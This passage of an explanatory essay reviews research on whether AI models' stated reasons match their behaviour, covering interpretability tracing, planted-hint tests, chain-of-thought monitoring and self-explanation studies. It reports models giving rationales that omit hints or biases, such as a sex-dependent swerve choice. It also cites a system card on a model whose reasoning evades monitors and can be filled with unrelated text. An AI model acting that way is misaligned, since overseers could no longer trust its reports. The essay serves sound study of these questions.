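"Because it moves towards the wall" would also have fitted the training levels. The agents had two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training but play no part in choosing actions. The critic gave its highest values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall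 all 114 times it got there. If they had inferred the agent's reason from its critic, they would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

More varied training can separate the candidate reasons. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level produced an agent that could find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to rely on colour more than shape. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone, since the rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line.

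### Carrying the one

A model can also describe a procedure that would have given the right answer but that it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model that divides its internal activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features influenced each other. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel path worked out that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two paths produced 95.

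When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the longer conversation as well and found the same features behind the 95.

The account is partly right. If the foil is 94, the last digit makes the difference, and the model did have features for adding a 6 and a 9. An experiment on another text, where the model was working out the year of a journal volume, confirmed the role of these features. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed its answer from 1995 to 1998. But if the foil is 85, the schoolbook reason is the carried 1, and the traced paths contain no carrying step. Instead, the estimate of about 92 appears to rule out 85, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

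This account would probably pass the variation test, because a model that can recite the schoolbook method would presumably mention no carrying for 36 plus 52. As far as the tracing shows, it fails the dependence test for 95 rather than 85, because the model never carries a 1 for the answer to depend on. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever parameter changes made its answers more accurate, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

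Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it showed only a fraction of what the model was doing, so it could have missed a carrying step. The example is also limited to a one-word answer, and a model that writes out its working first might depend on the written steps.

### Planning that training produced

Training can also produce a policy that compares alternatives, if doing so earns more reward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of this in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent was a neural network without a built-in planner or a model of the game, and it chose each move after three rounds of internal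 computation.

Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a route appeared but turned out to be blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point when the probes could read its plans reliably.

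A plan that can be read from an agent's activations might still have no effect on its moves. To test this, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and altered its activations to represent the long route as its path and the short one as unused. The agent then took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. When the test was pushing a box the long way, the agent did so in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% after random changes.

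Geiger and colleagues say a network carries out a computation if its internal states can be matched to the computation's steps, and changing those states has the same effects as changing the matching steps. The interventions provide this kind of evidence that the agent's plan leads to its move. The evidence that the agent rejects a plan because it predicts a bad outcome comes mostly from watching examples, including levels where walls appear or vanish partway through. If that evidence holds up, "because the short route is blocked" could be a true contrastive reason for this agent's choice. Unlike the payoffs in the two-action model, the blocked route is part of the input, and changing it changes the plan. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a few related agents and in one other game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

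Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the preceding line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they made the model plan for an unrelated word in 25 other poems, it ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to fit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

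The model represented both candidates before it wrote the line, which is one requirement for deliberation. The experiments show that the planned word shaped the line, but not how the model settled on "rabbit" rather than "habit". A stronger association with carrots might have been enough, without the model comparing the lines that each word would allow. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

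*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme the model writes. Only a change in the rhyme shows that the model uses the information, which is also why Bush and colleagues had to alter the agent's plans as well as read them.

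In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if the planned word both causes its own later appearance and shapes the words before it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, they found that the ability to plan grew with size. In models that plan, a feature for a word such as "accountant" is active before the word appears and causes the model to write "an" rather than "a". The contrastive reason for "an" is then a word the model has not yet written. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

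## Does reasoning written before the answer supply the reasons for it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered 95, so the description could not have affected that answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes down a carried 1 can use it when it adds the tens. A written comparison of two options could likewise determine which one the model chooses, in which case anyone could read the model's deliberation.

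Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it supplies the reasons for the answer. The model still has the prompt as input when it answers, so the answer may come directly from the prompt, regardless of the reasoning. The prompt also affects what reasoning the model writes. Suppose a language model screens loan applicants, and one applicant has a bad postcode and heavy debts. The model writes that her debts are too heavy, then refuses her the loan. The table shows how three experiments would turn out, depending on what led to the refusal.

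| Experiment | Debts decide, through the text | Postcode decides directly | Postcode decides what the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the text to call her debts light | approves | refuses | approves |
| Change to a good postcode, keep the text | refuses | approves | refuses |
| Change to a good postcode, let the model write new text | refuses | approves | approves |

Suppose a model writes about an applicant's debts and then refuses her a loan, but her postcode determines what it writes. The text causes the refusal, yet with the same debts and a better postcode, the model would have written about her good salary and approved the loan. An experimenter who only edits the text would miss the postcode's influence. Changing only the postcode and letting the model write again would not show whether the postcode affects the decision through the text or independently of it.

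### Swapping the reasoning

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. At each step it received a map as text, wrote its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down.

To find out when the model settled on a move, the researchers cut its reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose immediately. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the text and 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it stabilised, typically about halfway through the text. When the model wrote down a clear decision, as it often did, its preference had almost always stabilised earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The second half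 of a typical text therefore came too late to change the move, although it could have served as a check.

The researchers then combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. They tested 396 of these mismatched pairs, using about 10%, 50% or 90% of the borrowed reasoning. On average, the model gave the move from the reasoning's original decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning was included, and the move from the prompt's original decision only 0.13 to 0.17. With 90% of the reasoning, the model's top choice matched the reasoning's original move in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, where the prompt and the reasoning had led to the same move.

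The text affected the move, but the swap does not show which part of the text did so. Okcu and colleagues classified 68% of the sentences written before the preference settled as reading the map. So the borrowed text would often have described the wrong position, and the model may have relied on that description rather than on any argument for the move.

In a second experiment, the researchers made a much smaller change by adding one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning. The sentence claimed that, on another look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was the correct one. They grouped the results by the probability that the model had given its eventual move just before the added sentence.

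| Probability of the eventual move beforehand | Cases that switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

These rates cover 201 cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the sentence mattered. But the sentence that called a move correct gave no other reason for it. If a bare assertion can overturn a 95% preference, the model may depend on its text without depending on the reasons in it.

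The belief-action gap in the study's title measures how well the model's moves fit the information inside it. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's position from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued reaching each position. The gap is the difference in expected value, under those estimates, between the best move and the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 for moves made without reasoning and 0.268 for moves made after it, so reasoning brought the moves closer in expected value to the best ones.

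However, the model's knowledge of the map explained few of the changes in its preferred move. The researchers asked it separately about nearby walls, the key and the door, and the accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but had moved that way anyway. Neither "the way was clear" nor "the model didn't know about the wall" would have been a true reason for those moves. These results come from one small model on one grid.

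### Planting a hint

Editing the text cannot reveal a cause that the text leaves out. The planted-hint test looks for omissions by adding a cause that the tester already knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

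The hinted answer is the fact and the original answer is the foil. The hint caused the change from the original answer to the hinted one, so a full contrastive reason has to include the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they attributed an answer to an authority figure, or used examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. Both kinds of cue shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning mentioned neither cue.

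Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, giving them hints about the answers. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that the rates fell to 20% and 29% with potentially harmful prompts. All these rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do.

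Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and got higher rates. The hints below changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
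| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model might write that a professor favours C and then present its own argument for C as the deciding one. That text mentions the hint but doesn't give it as the reason, so Claude Sonnet 4's stricter test is closer to what a contrastive reason requires.

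By that judgement, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates are therefore hard to compare between studies. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have switched to the hinted option for unrelated reasons.

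Someone who sees only the final answer will learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the working anyway.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole planted-hint test in its subtitle, "Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization". A hint for C might lead a model to examine C first and find a persuasive argument for it. If the model would have dropped C without that argument, the argument is a real reason for the answer even if the text never mentions the hint. The test cannot rule this out because, like the table's last experiment, it changes the prompt and lets the model write new text. A tester could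 check for it by removing the hint and keeping the text. The planted-hint test does show that the text omits the hint's influence, so a reader who learns only the argument for C will wrongly expect the model to choose C without the hint.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI runs a related test on its own models, in which a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and tries to infer what it did. In some tasks, the monitor judges whether an added hint or other change influenced the answer. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and those it correctly clears, and a higher score means the first model is more monitorable.

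The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the reasoning of Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, even when nobody has asked Astra to evade a monitor. Most of the decline came from Astra's reasoning texts being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, much of the difference disappeared.

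It persisted in two sets of tasks, one involving destructive actions and the other adding a patient's opinion to a health question. The added material shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This resembles the lender's letter, except that the model wrote the rationale before the decision. On the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's had, so readers could sometimes have learned about the influence from the answer but not from the reasoning.

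Astra can also follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning much more reliably than earlier models. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Astra filled its reasoning with text about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Nothing in that text could have been its reason for the answer. The example shows that Astra can do this when asked, but not that it normally does.

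### The same answer to opposite questions

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a bias in the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", excluding pairs where the same answer to both could be right. The models sometimes answered Yes to both, or No to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

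Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered No when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered No. Its stated reason this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

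These arguments pass the variation test, since the argument changed when the claim did and fit the claim each time, but they fail the dependence test. The reason for the first No was that the place named first lies further north. When the question is reversed, the place named first lies further south, so the answer should become Yes. Gemini still answered No in 126 of 200 runs.

A single contradictory pair could result from random sampling, so Arcuschin and colleagues ran every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The model also had to lean towards Yes or No across similar questions, and the errors had to go in that direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had 0.04%, or two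 pairs. Newer models did not always have lower rates, and giving Claude a much larger allowance slightly raised its rate. Claude had often declined to answer for lack of information with the short allowance, but it sometimes invented grounds for a Yes or a No with the larger one.

Different wording might also lead the model to recall different facts, in which case its stated reasoning could be the real basis for its answer, even if the facts are wrong. Many pairs fit this explanation, because the model gave inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But across the eight models with enough unfaithful pairs to compare, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed in a median of 18% of those pairs. Probes also found signs of the lean towards Yes or No in the models' activations before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues call the evidence preliminary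 and do not claim to have established causation.

### When the model needs the text

A model could answer most of these questions without writing anything first. Defenders of written reasoning reply that it is more trustworthy when a task is too hard to answer that way. If a model cannot reach an answer in one pass through its layers, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text must contain steps that the answer depends on. The summary of Anthropic's 2025 study limits its conclusion to settings where written reasoning is not necessary. OpenAI similarly found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a task inside unrelated text when the task requires reasoning.

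The Decoder reports that models in the Anthropic study mentioned hints less often on more complex questions. This need not count against the reply, because a hint supplies the answer, so a model can answer even a very hard question without working it out.

Competition mathematics is a better test. Arcuschin and colleagues studied correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university contest. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model classified that step as obviously invalid. The problem calls for a proof, but the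 model could produce the right number without one, so its answer did not depend on the supposed examination. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary models they were paired with, which fits the reply.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Astra could still do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggest the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

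Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer, that reasoning can leave out what led the model to write it. A long calculation may include every step that produced a risk score but omit the postcode that led the model to choose a harsher formula. Many requests for contrastive reasons also concern judgements, such as loan decisions and diagnoses, where a model can output "refuse" or "flu" without any written reasoning. The reply gives little reason to trust written reasoning in those cases, and none to trust an explanation requested after the answer.

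## Are the reasons a model gives afterwards true of its behaviour?

After answering an addition problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely explained that it had carried the 1, but one case can't show how often such explanations are false. Researchers can measure this without looking inside a model, by comparing its explanations with what it does when the input changes. Two such studies seem to contradict each other. The first found that models usually failed to name the smallest change that would have flipped their own answers, while the second found that models' explanations made their answers to changed inputs easier to predict. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, led the first study and jointly led the second.

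### Asking a model where its answer would change

The search methods described earlier find a counterfactual by trying changed inputs on the model. Asking the model for one is much easier. If a language model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, his doctor can ask what would have made the rating low, and the model might answer "a blood pressure of 110". Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are true.

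To do that, they needed to know where each model's answers really change, so they built three sets of inputs small enough to list in full. The income table pairs every age from 17 to 96 with each of 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each one earns more than $50,000. The other two tables cover 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart patients. Running a model on every row reveals its decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. The researchers then asked the model to change each row so that it would have given the opposite answer.

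They scored the replies in two ways. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives the opposite answer when it sees the changed input in a fresh conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence it. *Excess distance* measures how much further the counterfactual went than it needed to:

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest input that flips the answer

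The distance here is each feature's change as a share of its full range, averaged over the features. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old, and the smallest change that would make it predict a high one is raising the age to 34. If the model gives 40 as the age that would have changed its prediction, its counterfactual is valid but six years too far. Six years is 6/79 of the age range, and averaging that with zero for education, which stays the same, gives an excess distance of about 0.04. If the model gives 32, its counterfactual is invalid.

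Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven models first for any change that would flip the answer and then, separately, for the smallest such change.

| Result | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, income data, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Counterfactuals that matched the true minimum, average of all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's o3: excess distance of valid counterfactuals on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

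When the models could name any change that would alter their answer, they named very large ones. For example, o3 gave the largest house in the table, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time when asked what would have made it price a house above $1.5 million. When the models had to find the smallest change that would alter their answer, they usually named one that was too small. The highest rate of finding the exact minimum was 31.5%, by Gemma 2 27B on the income data.

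An unstable decision boundary could have made valid counterfactuals look invalid. To check this, the researchers wrote 50 versions of the income prompt and ran Llama 3.3 70B on them with random sampling. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under all 50 versions. The researchers ran this check on only one model and one dataset, but the other models had the same kind of failures. Rewording the request or using three other distance measures also made little difference on Llama.

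Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either. When the researchers asked the models which of four houses was closest to a given one, the three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time. o3 made no mistakes on this test, but when it was asked for the smallest change, only about 40% of its answers were valid.

The written reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 suggests a different cause. In the 30 texts the researchers read, the reasoning compared possible changes and often mentioned a decision boundary, but it treated the boundary as some other model's and never addressed whether DeepSeek-R1's own answer would change. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The model seems to have been working out what makes houses expensive in the real world, and as with Miller's spider program, the answer need not be true of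 the model itself.

Newer models have since replaced all seven, but they make similar mistakes. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked 18 models questions about their own behaviour, including whether a given edit to the prompt would change their answer. In one case, they inserted a short misleading statement into a school arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5's answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, though both models had predicted no change. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that a request for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" would not make it write a loop. It wrote a loop in two of five attempts without the request and in all five with it.

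Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. A model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits will be right 95% of the time if it always predicts no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model does than a simple rule that ignores the particular example. By this measure, current models have a limited ability to predict their own behaviour. Several of the strongest models did worse than smaller ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

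### Predicting a model from its explanation

The second study tests whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model. This approach goes back to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a model outputs that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader will expect it to output that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation supports predictions like this. Other researchers had already tested whether explanations help people predict a model, but Chen and colleagues were the first to test whether free-text explanations help people predict its outputs on changed inputs.

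Their main measure, precision, is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as its explanation implies, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. In one case, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long been replaced. It was not much higher when the model wrote the explanation before the answer than when it wrote it after. Precision was also unrelated to how convincing people found an explanation, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make them any truer.

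A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, since a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the observer predict twice. The observer, itself a language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a changed version of the question. It predicts the answer to the changed version first without the explanation and then with it. The score is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

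NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the observer's error rate without the explanation, so NSG is the share of those errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new ones it causes. For GPT-5.2, the observer's accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. Dividing this gain of 9.55 points by the original error rate of 27.50% gives an NSG of 34.7%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't change the observer's accuracy, and a negative score means accuracy fell.

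The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 changed inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, the changed inputs were real records that differed from the original in one or two features, which avoided absurd combinations such as a 35-year-old who went through menopause after 40. The models gave their explanations before or after the answer, in random order. Averaged over five observers, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models. In the Qwen 3 family, the explanations addressed to the user helped observers more than the model's chain of thought did, although the chain of thought was more than five times as long.

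In one example, an employee had been in an entry-level sales job for less than two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed the record to give her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' new answers when they had read each model's own explanation. When the researchers swapped the explanations, all five got both answers wrong.

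### The car that swerved

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand, so the explanation may not have caused the errors in every case.

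In the clearest example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four people inside, or swerve and kill four people crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its stated reason was that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving, because swerving creates a new danger for people outside the car. The researchers then swapped the sexes of the two groups and changed nothing else.

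| Version | Continuing kills | Swerving kills | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | four men in the car | four women crossing | continue |
| Sexes swapped | four women in the car | four men crossing | swerve |

The stated reason applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the car should continue in one and swerve in the other. GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died both times, which suggests that sex made the difference, although its explanation didn't mention sex. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and justified the first by a principle against taking active measures to harm people. But the researchers recorded only one answer from each model to each version. If the two options were nearly tied, random sampling could have produced the reversal.

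Random sampling doesn't explain most of the observers' errors. The researchers ran two of the models repeatedly to find their most common answer to each question. An observer who always predicted that answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whereas observers using the models' explanations reached about 35% for both.

The income data give little support to the idea, which the swerving case might suggest, that models mislead mainly by hiding prejudice. Observers were more likely to be badly misled when a person's education or occupation changed than when these stayed the same, whereas changes of race, sex or age made no clear difference. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and cited her executive job. It reversed the prediction when the researchers made her black and divorced,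 although its explanation gave no reason to think these changes would matter.

The explanations were least useful on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means observers predicted its answers better without its explanations. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's explanations would therefore need a score for that model on that kind of question. The experiments date from January 2026, and all the proprietary models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have successors.

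### Human readers gain less

The observers in that study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a smaller study from the same month, tested people as well. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted how GPT-4, described to them as a "robot", would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, a gain of roughly 15 correct predictions in 700 that could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

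Their comments help explain the difference. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous.

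Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These figures may overstate the benefit, because the judges could decide that no prediction was possible, and some of the improvement may have come from doing so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also found that weaker observers gained more from explanations. Qwen3-32B, the worst at predicting without them, gained 11.9 points, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best, gained 4.8. Explanations give weak observers some information that better ones could have worked out alone. Hong and Roth asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for explanations, so the results for human readers concern a model several generations old.

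### The right direction, the wrong distance

The findings of the two Mayne studies are compatible if models can often identify which features matter and in which direction, but not how large a change would change the answer. The earlier applicant, for example, earned £30,000 and scored 8 when she needed 10, and each extra £10,000 was worth 2 points. If the explanation says that her income was too low, an observer will correctly predict approval for someone with the same experience who earns £60,000. But if she asks for the lowest income that would have been enough and the answer is £35,000, that counterfactual is false even though it also cites income, because she would score only 9 and be refused.

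Details of both studies support this reading. In the first, models nearly always crossed the boundary when any change would do, so their changes went in the right direction. In the second, the researchers had sorted ages, salaries and other numbers into broad bands, such as 25 to 54 years old, so an observer rarely needed to know an exact threshold. Even then, explanations removed at most about a third of the observers' errors.

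The second study is also weaker evidence about contrastive reasons than its average suggests. The model's answer stayed the same on many of the changed inputs. Observers without an explanation too often predicted a different answer in these cases, and reading the explanation corrected some of these errors. With Qwen3-32B as observer, accuracy rose by 18.4 points on these inputs but by only 11.9 points overall, so the gain must have been smaller than 11.9 points on the inputs where the answer changed. By the same calculation, the other four observers also gained less than their overall average on those inputs. A contrastive reason has to account for the foil, but the explanations helped observers less in predicting when a model would produce the foil than in predicting that it would repeat its answer.

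Therefore, if the refused applicant asks a language model why it refused her rather than approving her, the feature it names is worth considering, especially if the model has done well on similar questions. Any figure it gives for how much that feature would have to change needs checking, which takes one more run of the model with the feature changed by that amount.

### Does the model know something an observer can't?

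Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from how you look or what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models by examining whether a model's report about itself draws on internal states that an outside observer can't reach. If it does, the model's own account could include reasons that outside study would never find.

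Mayne, Kang and colleagues think they have evidence that it does. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, as in the example of the sales employee. Models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But most of the benefit remained when the explanations were replaced. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from information that an unrelated model also supplied.

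Some of the remaining advantage could come from the model's written reasoning, which it can reread when it explains itself. This can't be the only source, because the Gemma 3 models don't write out reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five. GPT-5.2 also kept its advantage with reasoning switched off.

A bigger problem is that each replacement explanation came from a model explaining its own answer, not the first model's. Sonnet's remarks about low pay were a poor guide to GPT-5.2 because they were about Sonnet. The swap shows that the explanations carry information specific to the model that wrote them, which counts against the idea that any plausible explanation would do equally well. It doesn't show that an observer who had studied GPT-5.2 would have missed the importance of time at the company.

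The advantage might also arise without any introspection. The same parameters produce a model's answers and its explanations. If a model has learned to associate short tenure strongly with leaving, that association will affect its predictions and also make it likely to mention tenure when asked for a reason. Likewise, a manager who believes new staff tend to leave would cite tenure whether or not she had noticed what she was thinking when she judged a particular employee.

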